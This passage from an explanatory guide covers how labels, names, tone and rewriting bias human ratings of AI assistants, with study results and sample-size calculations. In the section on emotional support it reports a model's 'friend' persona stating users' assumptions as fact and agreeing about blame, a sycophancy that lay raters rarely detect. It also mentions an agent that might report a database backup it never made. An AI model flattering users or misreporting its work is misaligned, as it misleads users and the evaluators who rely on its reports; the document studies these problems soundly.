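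The clinicians' guesses about which reply was the AI's were right 45% of the time, which is not reliably different from chance (p = 0.27). Counting each of the 104 pairs of replies as one guess gives a 95% interval of about 35% to 55%. The clinicians couldn't consistently recognise the AI's replies, though they may have had a slight ability to do so. They rated the AI higher for emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05), but the difference in scientific quality (3.46 against 3.21) could be due to chance. Four experts wrote the column, and one of them wrote two thirds of the expert replies tested, so the result is weak evidence about experts in general.

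The clinicians' guesses were much more strongly related to their ratings. Replies they believed an expert had written averaged 4.12 for emotional empathy, and those they believed an AI had written averaged 2.42. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias in favour of experts.

However, the clinicians formed their own beliefs about who wrote each reply. Someone who finds a reply cold may conclude that an AI wrote it, in which case the low opinion causes the guess. The gap of about 1.9 standard deviations suggests that this happened often, because it is roughly seven times the effect on empathy ratings that Reis and colleagues found when they assigned the labels "human" and "AI" at random. Clinicians may be more prejudiced than the public, but a difference that large would be surprising.

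The comparison between the AI and the experts is more reliable than this dispute might suggest. The clinicians' guesses about who wrote each reply were almost unrelated to the true author, so any bias towards replies they thought experts had written would have helped the AI about as often as the experts.

Recognising the source doesn't always bias the ratings either. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users and therapists identified the author well above chance, but their ability to do so did not significantly predict their ratings. However, such a test could miss a bias if people marked down replies they recognised as AI and marked up those they recognised as human, because the two effects could cancel out.

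### Adjusting for correct guesses

When many raters guess correctly, an analyst can try to estimate what would have happened if they hadn't. Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023), in *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, developed a method for drug trials, in which patients often recognise the drug by its side effects:

1. Split the participants into four groups by what they received (drug or placebo) and what they guessed.
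2. Estimate the spread of scores in each group.
3. Draw a new sample from these estimates in which half the people guessed correctly.
4. Compare drug and placebo in the new sample, then repeat the draw 100 times and average the results.

In a set of simulated trials, the drug had no effect, but patients who thought they had received it reported feeling better. An ordinary analysis found a false benefit in 78% of these trials, and the adjusted analysis did so in 3%.

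They then applied it to a trial of microdosing, which means taking very small amounts of a psychedelic drug such as LSD. Participants had guessed their treatment correctly 72% of the time. After the adjustment, the drug's advantage on a mood scale fell from 6.4 points to 2.7 and was no longer significant. Its advantage in self-reported energy fell from 11.5 points to 6.8 and was still significant, but only barely. The adjustment hardly changed the results of computerised tests of thinking, which don't depend on how people think they are doing.

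The method assumes that beliefs affect scores and not the other way round. Suppose that 100 people rate each version of the company's assistant and then guess which one they saw:

| | Guessed "new" | Guessed "old" |
|---|---|---|
| New version | 70 people, average rating 6 | 30 people, average rating 4 |
| Old version | 30 people, average rating 6 | 70 people, average rating 4 |

The new version averages 5.4 and the old one 4.6. If the analyst reweights the groups so that half the guesses are correct, both average 5.0.

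The adjusted result is correct if the two versions are equally good, most raters recognise the new one by its emoji, and people give higher ratings to whatever they believe is new. But the same table would result if 70% of the new version's answers and 30% of the old version's were good, and raters gave good answers a 6 and poor ones a 4, then guessed that the good ones came from the new version. The adjustment would then remove a real improvement of 0.8 points.

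Szigeti and colleagues call it *malicious unblinding* when patients recognise a drug by its side effects and their hopes then raise their scores. In *benign unblinding*, patients guess correctly because they feel better. The researchers warn that in the benign case their method can hide a real benefit through collider bias, which arises when an analyst adjusts for something that both the treatment and the outcome influence. To see which case applied to microdosing, they looked at people's reasons for their guesses. The main clue was physical or perceptual sensations for 55% and mental benefits for 23%. This supports the adjustment, although people may not know why they guessed as they did.

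AI evaluators could also ask raters why they guessed a particular source. "It used emoji" suggests that the rater recognised a habit, while "the code ran" suggests that the rater noticed better work. This distinction is harder to draw for tone, because a rater may recognise a model by its warmth and also like warmth. The same sentence then both reveals the source and improves the answer, and reweighting the guesses cannot separate these effects. Szigeti and colleagues also caution that the adjusted results are less reliable in small samples, and consider the adjustment inferior to a trial in which the blinding works.

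### GPT-4o against GPT-5, without their usual style

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was colder and less creative, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o about a day later. An anonymous developer then put a blind test online, VentureBeat reported that month. In each of 5, 10 or 20 rounds, visitors chose between two answers to the same prompt, one from each model. At the end they learned which model they had preferred. A slight majority of those who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5.

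This says very little about users in general. People chose whether to take the test and whether to post the result, and those whose results were surprising or supported their side of the argument had more reason to post. No one counted the people who didn't post. People could also repeat the test until they liked the result.

The developer had also told both models to give short answers without formatting, "because else its too easy to see which one is which". This was a sensible way to protect the blinding, but it removed much of what people were arguing about, since users who missed GPT-4o often missed its warmer and more expansive manner. The developer also used a version of GPT-5 that didn't reason before answering. The result is more accurately described as a test of how well each model writes short, plain answers, which is only one of the things people use them for. VentureBeat describes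 it as a test of the models' baseline language abilities.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, ran a more formal comparison. Its evaluators held live conversations with both models under the names "Model A" and "Model B", which it reassigned at random for each conversation. They assessed each model on 13 points, including tone and emotional intelligence, explained their judgements in writing, and marked their overall preference on a seven-point scale. This kind of test can include the style that users argued about, but evaluators who know the models may recognise them, so it is more important to ask them to guess which model is which.

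### Hiding the name in the middle of ordinary use

Scale AI collects votes for its Showdown leaderboard from people using a chat app for their own purposes. Users pick a model by name and start chatting. Occasionally, the app offers to answer the next message twice, once with the current model and once with another. It hides both models' names until the user votes, then continues the conversation with the answer the user preferred.

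The prompts are therefore real, but users know for most of the conversation which model they are talking to. They have just read several of its replies and may recognise the next one. They may also have picked it because they like how it writes. Scale AI's ranking formula includes a term for the model already in use, which removes the average advantage or disadvantage of being that model. But a single average can't account for some models being easier to recognise than others.

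Both answers appear on the screen as the models write them, so users can see which model is slower. Even after accounting for length and formatting, Scale AI found that users preferred slower answers, perhaps because they take a delay as a sign of careful thought. It therefore adjusts for loading time as it does for style. This adjustment alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd place to 7th. As with length, the adjustment may remove some real advantage if slower models also write better answers. Scale AI could instead hide the difference in speed by holding back both answers until the slower one is ready, though its users would have to wait longer.

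### Users will know the name anyway

A common objection to blind ratings is that they measure an artificial situation. People who use ChatGPT know they are using it, and their opinion of it is part of their experience. Medical trials have the same problem. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* explains that blinding is better suited to trials that test whether a treatment works under ideal conditions than to trials meant to resemble routine care.

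The objection is right about adoption, meaning whether people will choose a system, keep using it and follow its advice. An evaluator who wants to predict adoption, like the hospital testing its chatbot, should show the name. Whether a system behaves well is a different question. Suppose the company's new assistant leads by 0.6 points when users see the version names and by 0.4 when they don't, and the blinding worked. The company can attribute 0.4 points of the lead to the new version's behaviour. It can expect the full 0.6-point lead among its users only while the new version's reputation lasts.

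Adoption also depends on things that ratings of answers don't measure. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests over GPT-4o, describes users who had built their work around how the model behaved and lost access to it without notice. Others wanted to choose which model they talked to. Even a perfect blind test that GPT-5 won easily would not have addressed these complaints, though a blind test could have checked others, such as the claim that GPT-5 wrote less creatively.

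Users also don't always know which model they are talking to. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the system could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had selected.

The objection is stronger for live conversations, because a blind chat may test the system on messages that its real users would never send. Evaluators can reduce this problem by taking messages that people wrote to a named product, sending them to both systems, and hiding the names only when someone judges the answers. Showdown comes close to this. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* post on GPT-5 describes how the company checked whether Showdown's setting explained the low rank of GPT-5's reasoning version. It asked annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with 12 other models, and GPT-5 won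 most of the votes against only one of them. In this case, at least, the artificial test and ordinary use gave similar results.

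## Experiments that vary name, style and content separately

A blind test takes the name away from both systems, so it can't show how much the name itself was worth. A *factorial experiment* can, because it pairs every name with every system. The company with the new assistant would randomly divide its users into four groups instead of two. Two groups talk to a version under its own name, as before, and two talk to a version under the other one's name. Suppose the average ratings are:

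| | Shown as "old" | Shown as "new" |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5.00 | 5.15 |
| New version | 5.45 | 5.60 |

Labelling either version "new" raises its rating by 0.15 points, as the comparison within each row shows. The new version scores 0.45 points higher under either name, as the comparison within each column shows. The name therefore accounts for 0.15 of the original 0.60-point difference. A blind test might give the new version a slightly different lead, because users who see no name may still form a belief about what they are using.

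The two parts add up to 0.60 because the name "new" raises both versions' scores by the same amount. If the old version had scored only 5.05 under that name, the name would have added 0.05 points to the old version's score and 0.15 to the new one's. The name's share would then depend on whether the analyst switched the name or the version first, just as tone's share depended on the order. The factorial experiment measures such an interaction but doesn't prevent it.

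### What is left after name and tone

In the earlier calculation, tone accounted for 0.38 points. That leaves 0.60 − 0.15 − 0.38 = 0.07 points for everything else, including better advice.

Random assignment supports the 0.15 points for the name and the 0.45 for the version, but how much of the 0.45 comes from tone still depends on the mediation analysis. It would therefore be rash to tell the engineers that their better advice raised ratings by 0.07 points. If the analyst switches tone before version, tone accounts for 0.2375 points and 0.2125 remain. If easy problems explain the whole link between warmth and ratings, tone accounts for nothing and all 0.45 remain.

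The subtraction also assumes that the name doesn't affect ratings by changing the tone. If the name "new" leads to warmer conversations, the resulting points are counted in both the 0.15 and the 0.38, so the remainder is too small. The company can check for this by comparing how often each version is warm under the two names. To avoid relying on assumptions about tone, it has to set the tone itself by rewriting answers.

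### The balanced placebo design

Drug researchers call their version of this experiment the *balanced placebo design*, in which they cross what people are told they are getting (drug or placebo) with what they actually get. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* (Atlas, 2023) says that researchers first developed the design to study alcohol.

People who receive a placebo and know it provide the baseline. As *A novel provocation protocol to identify nocebo effects in clinical practice* explains, two comparisons with that baseline separate the effects:

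- People who are told "drug" but receive a placebo show the effect of expectation alone.
- People who are told "placebo" but receive the drug show the effect of the drug alone.

The fourth group receives the drug and knows it, so its results combine the effect of the drug, the effect of being told "drug", and any interaction between the two. Ordinary trials assume there is no interaction when they subtract the placebo group's improvement from the drug group's. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* (Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel, 2011) describes how to test this assumption. The effects interact if being told "drug" changes the results more, or less, for people who receive the drug than for people who receive the placebo.

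Expectation can interact with a drug's effect on one outcome but not on another. Atlas reports that the painkiller remifentanil and expectation had additive effects on pain but interacted in their effect on attention. In another study, expectations changed pain when people received lidocaine but not when they received a placebo. Finding no interaction in ratings of an AI's helpfulness therefore doesn't rule one out in ratings of its safety.

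Some researchers run only half of the design, giving everyone a placebo and telling half of them that it is the drug. Reis and colleagues, and Keung and So, similarly gave everyone the same advice or the same chatbot under different labels. This approach needs fewer people, but it can't show whether a label would have the same effect on ratings of a better or worse system.

### Two of the four groups hear something false

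In the company's experiment, the on-screen label is false for everyone who gets the old version labelled "new" or the new version labelled "old". Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) argue in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* that this kind of false labelling differs from an ordinary blind trial. Participants in a blind trial know that they will get either a drug or a placebo, so the researchers withhold information but don't lie.

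The American Psychological Association's rules, which Miller and colleagues quote, allow deception only if the study is valuable enough to justify it and no honest method would work. Researchers must not deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe distress. They must also explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data. That deadline would often be too late for AI advice that somebody might act on. A person who believes that a doctor wrote the answer about their medication should learn the truth before leaving the session.

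Debriefing doesn't give people a choice about being deceived. Miller and colleagues therefore propose *authorised deception*, in which the consent form says that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed part of the study and will explain it afterwards. This could make people suspicious of the labels. Enck and colleagues cite an experiment on pain in which authorised deception did not distort the results, though people may be quicker to doubt a chatbot's name than the contents of the cream used in that experiment.

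Participants in drug studies may wonder why they are being told what they are about to receive. A name is less likely to raise this question in chatbot studies, because people expect to see one on the screen. However, someone who uses the old version every day may recognise it when it is named "new". If such users disbelieve the false name, the experiment will underestimate the name's effect on ratings among people who believe it.

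### Relationship advice under exchanged authors

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, crossed the real author of a text with the stated author. They used 100 pieces of advice for a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Each participant saw one label throughout and rated five texts. In the first experiment, the average ratings of overall quality on a five-point scale were:

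| | Labelled "human" | No label | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

The real author clearly mattered. The label's effect did not reach the researchers' strict significance threshold (p = 0.038 against 0.01), although the averages in both rows fall in the expected order. Of the 931 recruits, 288 could not recall their instructions, so the labels may have been too easy to miss.

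In a second experiment, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page with an icon. Texts labelled "human" now scored 3.91 and texts labelled "AI" 3.60 ($d = 0.26$), almost the same standardised effect that Reis and colleagues found for the empathy of medical advice. The actual author had about twice as large an effect ($d = 0.53$), and the two effects did not clearly interact (p = 0.096). Festor and colleagues describe the evidence of bias against AI labels as limited. The second experiment seems to better show how a label affects ratings when people notice it, and its effect on overall quality there was modest.

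On one item, raters judged whether the author seemed to experience similar emotions to the person in trouble. The real author made no detectable difference to the ratings, but the "human" label raised them from 3.08 to 3.41. The label is relevant to this item because raters were judging the author's feelings as well as the wording.

The researchers excluded people who could not recall their instructions, which may have made the groups less comparable. The first experiment's final groups contained 218 people with the "human" label, 268 with "AI" and 155 with none. If the groups started out equal in size, the researchers excluded half of the people without a label, compared with about 14% of those who saw "AI". Analysing everyone in their assigned group would avoid this problem but would dilute the effect.

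The texts were also unusual because all the writers, human or machine, had been asked to sound human, and the researchers picked the texts that earlier readers had found most human. This made the false labels believable, but it makes the results weaker evidence about GPT-4's usual advice.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

A label is easy to swap because it is separate from the text, but changing the tone or layout means rewriting the answer. A person can do this carefully but slowly, while a language model can produce thousands of rewrites quickly.

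Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, used a language model to vary style and content independently. For each of 24 questions about values, such as whether family is important, GPT-4o wrote two answers that took opposite sides. The researchers had these answers rewritten in 16 styles, one for each combination of long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or unsure, and warm or cold. Reward models and language model judges then chose between answers on behalf of a described user. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, the judges tended to choose the one in the preferred style. An ordinary set of chatbot answers would contain too few such conflicts to show this clearly.

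The rewrites need independent checks. In *EVALUESTEER*, human checkers judged 98.6% of the sampled texts valid, based on questions such as whether each text kept its stance and had the intended style. That standard suits a one-sided answer about family values, but medical advice needs a stricter one. A checker could list every fact, warning, qualification and question in the original, mark each as kept, altered or missing in the rewrite, and note any additions. The model that did the rewriting should not be the only checker, since it may miss the kinds of changes it tends to make. The failure rate also matters, because discarding failed rewrites leaves a sample of answers that are easy to restyle.

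Confidence is the hardest style to vary, because a strict checker would reject a rewrite that dropped the "probably" from "probably shingles".

Shortening answers can also change their content, as Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, found by accident. Han was training a model to write short, plain answers and wanted comparison texts of the same length. To make them, Han cut long answers off at the end of a sentence. This changed much more than the length of the 519 texts:

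| Share of texts containing | Before cutting | After cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 33.7% | 8.7% |
| Requests for more information | 25.4% | 7.1% |
| Hedges | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| Lists | 58.0% | 15.2% |

Answers tend to commit to something at the start and leave questions and qualifications for later, so cutting an answer short tends to remove them. Nobody rated these training texts, but an evaluator who trimmed answers to equal length before showing them to raters would cause the same loss. For example, a trimmed answer about painkillers might recommend one but omit the warning about warfarin.

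Han then made a set of short texts that kept the hedges and questions, but this fix introduced a new difference. 15.2% of these texts ended on a question, compared with 3.1% of the other short texts, because a 150-character answer that contains a question usually has to end on it.

In a separate test, Han told the models how long their answers should be and counted the required risk warnings in answers about investments. When no length was assigned, the model trained on short answers gave these warnings about 22 percentage points less often than the original model. When answers were limited to 200 characters, there was no clear difference. A third model, trained to include the warnings, gave far more of them at every length. Short answers can therefore contain the warnings, but a model that merely writes less tends to leave them out. Han cautions that it isn't possible to confirm from the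 records which model produced the original disclosure answers.

### Rewriting twice

Rewriting an answer can change more than the intended style, even if the facts stay the same. A model asked only to make an answer warmer may also correct its spelling and tidy its sentences. If raters then prefer the warmer version, they may be responding to the corrected spelling rather than the warmth.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting every answer twice. They turn a warm answer plain, then turn the plain rewrite warm again, and compare the two rewrites. The original drops out of the comparison. With $R$ for the rating and $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for answer $y$ rewritten in tone $w$, the effect of warmth on an originally warm answer is

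$$R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, \text{plain}), \text{warm})) - R(\text{Re}(y, \text{plain})).$$

A plain answer goes through the same steps in the opposite order. Averaging over all the answers gives the estimated effect of warmth.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did, and had a reward model score the reviews. One review with added errors scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the vowel appear to lower the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the whole set, the estimate from comparing originals with rewrites moved further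 from zero as the researchers added more errors, while the estimate from comparing two rewrites stayed close to zero.

They prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. Rewriting must have the same side effects whether it makes an answer warmer or plainer, and those side effects must add the same amount to the score whatever the tone. The first assumption could easily fail for warmth. If the model adds a sentence whenever it makes an answer warm and deletes one whenever it makes an answer plain, the warm rewrite is always longer. Rewriting a second time doesn't remove this difference, so the method measures the combined effect of warmth and length.

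Reber and colleagues tested reward models, which score text cheaply. Having GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. People could rate the same kind of pairs, but both texts would be GPT-4o rewrites, so the effect might differ for the answers users normally see.

For single answers, the company could test all eight combinations of two versions, two names and two tones. Random assignment would then support an estimate of the effect of tone as well as that of the name. In live conversations, the assistant would have to restyle each reply before the user saw it.

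### Exchanging labels between matched items

The most careful label experiment so far used AI agents as raters. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 language models that searched the web for products, hotels or scientific papers and selected the ones that fitted a request. They first established which websites each model tended to favour or avoid. They then paired an item from a favoured site with one from an avoided site, where both met exactly the same requirements according to a judge that could not see the source.

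Each model saw every pair four times, with titles and descriptions unchanged:

| Presentation | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, favoured site | B, avoided site |
| 2 | B, avoided site | A, favoured site |
| 3 | A, avoided site | B, favoured site |
| 4 | B, favoured site | A, avoided site |

Items A and B each appear under both labels and in both positions. If a model favours A or always picks the first item, this adds equally to the totals for the two labels, so any difference between the totals comes from the label.

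In all 36 combinations of model and task, the favoured label raised an item's chance of selection, by 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points. Three of the differences for hotels could be due to chance. The effect was strongest in shopping, where it was at least 19 points for every model.

Exchanging the labels would cancel out differences between the items even if the items were not matched. Matching makes the choice close enough for a label to change it, so the results apply to close choices. Some evidence suggests that sources also matter when the items are less evenly matched. In ordinary searches, when an item from a favoured site met one requirement fewer than an item from an avoided site and the model selected only one of them, it typically selected the worse item 68% of the time. When the worse item came from the avoided site, the figure was 2%. But the researchers did not exchange labels in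 that comparison, so the items may have differed in other ways.

Some of this reliance on the source may be a response to missing information. When a request specified a price but the descriptions omitted it, Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both items. Five models then chose the favoured site 3 to 28 points less often, as one would expect if a source deserves more weight when an item is harder to judge. Most of the preference remained, however.

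They also showed how a name can acquire a reputation. They trained three small models on product choices in which the better product carried one invented shop name 80% of the time. Afterwards, when two products were equally good, the models picked that shop's product in 70% to 75% of pairs.

The same layout would work for chatbot answers. An evaluator could pair two answers of similar quality to the same question, swap the model names, and show each labelling in both orders. Unlike a language model, a person would remember the pair, so each of the four presentations should go to different people.

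### Choices that decide whether the study works

Someone who sees the same kind of answer under two names can guess what the study is about, which is a reason to give each person only one label, as Reis and colleagues did. Showing each person both labels cancels out differences between lenient and harsh raters, but the first condition may influence the second. Festor and colleagues sensibly combined the two approaches by showing each person a single label but texts by both kinds of author.

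Asking raters what they expect, after they see the label and before they see the answer, helps to interpret a null result. Von Felten and colleagues knew that their claims about the mouse had raised students' expectations, so they could rule out that students had ignored the claims. But the question can affect people. Atlas describes an experiment in which people learned which signals came before something unpleasant. When the signals changed meaning, those who had been rating their expectations adjusted their bodily responses more slowly. Asking only a random half of the raters would show whether the question changes their ratings.

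The control condition should resemble the treatment in everything except the feature under test. In drug trials, an *active placebo* imitates a drug's side effects so that patients can't use them to guess which treatment they received. Similarly, an AI answer rewritten to be warmer should be compared with one rewritten just as heavily in a plain tone, and a system named "new" should be compared with one given another name, rather than no name. Schimpf and colleagues used written questions as this kind of control for their career chatbot.

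*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data. It matters most when a result is ambiguous. Han tested whether the shortness of the training texts or their rewritten style had made a model more likely to answer questions that it should have left open. Han decided in advance which results from shortened comparison texts would support each explanation, and that anything in between would leave the matter unresolved. The rate of answering rose by 0.82 percentage points with the styled texts, fell by 1.53 with the long originals and fell by 0.49 with the shortened ones. Han therefore reported that the cause was unresolved, although the middle result could easily have been presented as partial support for length.

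The study also has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For the label effect of $d = 0.27$ on the empathy of medical advice, that is 216 per group, or 432 in all. A 90% chance would take 289 per group.

A factorial experiment can estimate both the label effect and the system effect from the same 432 people, with 108 in each of the four cells. Detecting an interaction takes many more people. If a label raises one system's ratings by 0.27 standard deviations more than the other's, the study needs 431 people per cell, or 1,724 in all, to detect the difference.

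A study needs more participants if some don't notice the label. If 31% miss it, as may have happened in the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, and the analysis keeps them, as it should, the effect shrinks to 0.19 and the study needs 453 people per group. Showing both labels to each participant reduces the number needed, to about 108 in total if the two ratings correlate at 0.5.

Having each person rate more answers helps only up to a point, because a harsh rater rates every answer harshly. In the same experiment, differences between raters made up 29% of the variation in quality ratings. If 0.27 is the effect on single ratings and each person rates five answers, 93 people per group would be enough, but having each person rate more answers could not reduce that number below 62. The study also needs many varied answers, because ratings of the same four answers provide little evidence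 about other answers, even with a thousand raters.

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the name's effect of 0.15 points is only 0.125 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 1,000 people per name. The company's own question is harder to answer, because detecting a difference as small as the remaining 0.07 points would take about 4,600 people per group, even in an experiment that isolated it perfectly.

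The table lists what each design removes from a comparison of ratings and what still affects the result:

| Design | Influence it removes | Influence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, each system under its own name | Differences between users, dates and topics | Name, style and content combined |
| Sham system | Any real help from AI | Belief, and the wish to please the experimenter |
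| Same answer under different labels | Differences between answers | The label, whether or not it is reasonable to rely on it |
| Blinding | The displayed name | Style, and guesses about the source |
| Style control | The average effect of the features it counts, with any content that goes along with them | Style that it doesn't count |
| Replayed conversations under new labels | The link between the user's belief and the rater's | Differences between what users know and what a transcript shows |
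| Every name with every system | The link between a system and its name | Style and content combined |
| Answers rewritten once in a new style | Differences in content, if the checks are good | Marks of rewriting |
| Answers rewritten twice | Marks that both rewrites share | Side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite |
| Matched items with labels and order exchanged | Differences in content and position | The label's effect on close choices |

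## Checking ratings against what the system did

Even if a company hides the version names and equalises the answers' tone and length, ratings of two versions of its assistant are still only people's impressions. These steps stop names and style from affecting the ratings, but they don't help raters notice what an answer contains. If the new version presents a guess as a fact and no rater notices, the fault won't lower its score.

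Evaluators can compare ratings with three kinds of outside measure. A *task outcome* is what a person achieved with the system, such as how long a job took or whether the code worked. In *expert coding*, trained people use written definitions to mark whether each answer contains a specific behaviour. A *log* is an automatic record of actions, such as the files an AI agent changed. If an agent reports that it has backed up a database, the user may rate it highly, but the evaluator needs a log to check whether the backup exists.

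### Comfort and agreement in emotional support

When someone writes that a friend ignored them on purpose, a reply can comfort them without accepting that the friend meant it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, measured comfort and agreement separately. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answer 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or sought advice. It answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as the writer's close friend and once as their therapist.

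Working with a clinical psychologist, the researchers defined nine behaviours. Two other language models marked each behaviour as present or absent in about 9,000 responses and rated its strength from 1 to 4 if it was present. A factor analysis, which looks for measurements that rise and fall together, sorted the nine into three groups:

- *Soothe*: recognising feelings, calming the person and affirming their worth
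- *Reframe*: offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology or gently questioning the person's moral judgement
- *Endorse*: stating the person's assumptions as fact, agreeing about who is to blame or heightening the emotion

Both personas soothed more than the default, but they changed endorsement in opposite directions. The changes are in standard deviations:

| Persona | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
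|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The "friend" stated an uncertain motive or outcome as fact 13 percentage points more often than the "therapist", and agreed with the user's moral judgement 7 percentage points more often. The two did not differ reliably in how often they heightened the emotion, so most of the extra endorsement was calmly worded.

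Chi and colleagues then asked 94 American adults to judge responses to 30 of the posts. Each person read one post and its three responses without knowing that an AI had written them or which persona it had used. They filled in a plain-language version of the same form and rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. Two clinically trained annotators had independently coded 60 of these responses. Both had marked a form of endorsement in 30 cases, and a majority of the lay raters also marked it in 18 of those (60%).

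The lay raters found the personas about equally helpful, with average ratings of 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. The researchers had decided in advance to call the friend and therapist equivalent if their average ratings differed by less than half a point. The estimated difference was 0.10, with a 90% interval from −0.08 to 0.27.

Chi and colleagues conclude that preference-based evaluations have a blind spot. The evidence that lay raters struggle to recognise endorsement is fairly good, although the 60% figure is imprecise (95% interval 42% to 75%) and reframing was only slightly higher, at 67%. Agreement between individual lay raters is stronger evidence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.08 for endorsement, 0.27 for reframing and 0.29 for soothing.

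The equal helpfulness ratings are weaker evidence of a blind spot. Even if raters noticed every assumption stated as fact and deducted a whole point for it, stating assumptions as fact 13 percentage points more often would lower the friend's average on these posts by only 0.13 points, well within the half-point margin. Raters may also have noticed the endorsement and approved of it. A more direct test would compare the ratings of responses with and without expert-confirmed endorsement.

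Approving of endorsement isn't always a mistake, since someone whose landlord has cheated them may need to hear that they were wronged. Chi and colleagues accept this. They did not measure how anyone felt or acted after reading a response, so their concern that endorsement could make distress or conflict worse is plausible but untested here.

### What missed behaviour does to a safety rating

The lay raters had a definition of each behaviour and were looking for it. Someone who gives an answer a single safety score isn't prompted to look for specific behaviours and would probably miss more of them.

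Missed cases also make systems look more alike than they are. Let $p$ be the share of a system's answers that contain a behaviour, $s$ the share of those cases that raters detect, and $c$ the share of other answers that they correctly leave unmarked. The share they report is then

$$q = sp + (1 - c)(1 - p).$$

For endorsement, the lay majority had an $s$ of 0.60 and a $c$ of 0.86. With these values, a system that endorses in 40% of its answers would appear to do so in 32.4%, and one that endorses in 20% would appear to do so in 23.2%. The real gap of 20 points shrinks to 9.2. An evaluator would need nearly five times as many answers to have the same chance of detecting the gap.

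An evaluator who knows $s$ and $c$ can correct for this by dividing the reported gap by $s + c - 1$, which is 0.46 here. But the correction works only if raters detect the behaviour equally well in both systems. Suppose the system that endorses more is also more pleasant, and raters therefore detect only 40% of its endorsements. They would then report endorsement in 24.4% of its answers, almost the same as the 23.2% they report for the other system. Developers could unintentionally cause this by training a model to sound more supportive.

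Rare faults can be invisible in an average rating even when raters notice every one. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous and gets a 1 instead of a 7, the average falls by only 0.006 points. A safety evaluation therefore needs to both average the scores and count specific faults.

### Developers who felt faster

Users can also misjudge how much a system helped. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a trial for METR, which evaluates AI models. They recruited 16 developers to complete 246 real programming tasks in software projects that the developers had worked on for five years on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor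 Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results correspond to the following times with AI:

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured in the trial | 119 |

The interval around the measured result is 102 to 139 minutes. The developers believed that AI had reduced their time by a fifth, but it had probably increased it by about that much.

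They were reasonably good at predicting how long tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, which nobody can observe on a single task.

The researchers also labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings. In the usable recordings, developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and sitting idle. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed. A high rating for ease could be accurate without being evidence that the AI saved time.

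The measured times also depended partly on perception, because developers reported how long each task took. Still, it is easier to report the minutes spent on a task than to estimate how long it would have taken under other conditions. The researchers could also check the reports against the recordings.

The slowdown may not apply to current AI coding tools. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

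These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to define. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

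Developers' expectations may also have had some basis. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save substantial time.

Self-reported gains are now much larger than anything these trials measured. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that people typically thought AI had made them three times as fast and had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the 2025 result may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have lowered their expectations.

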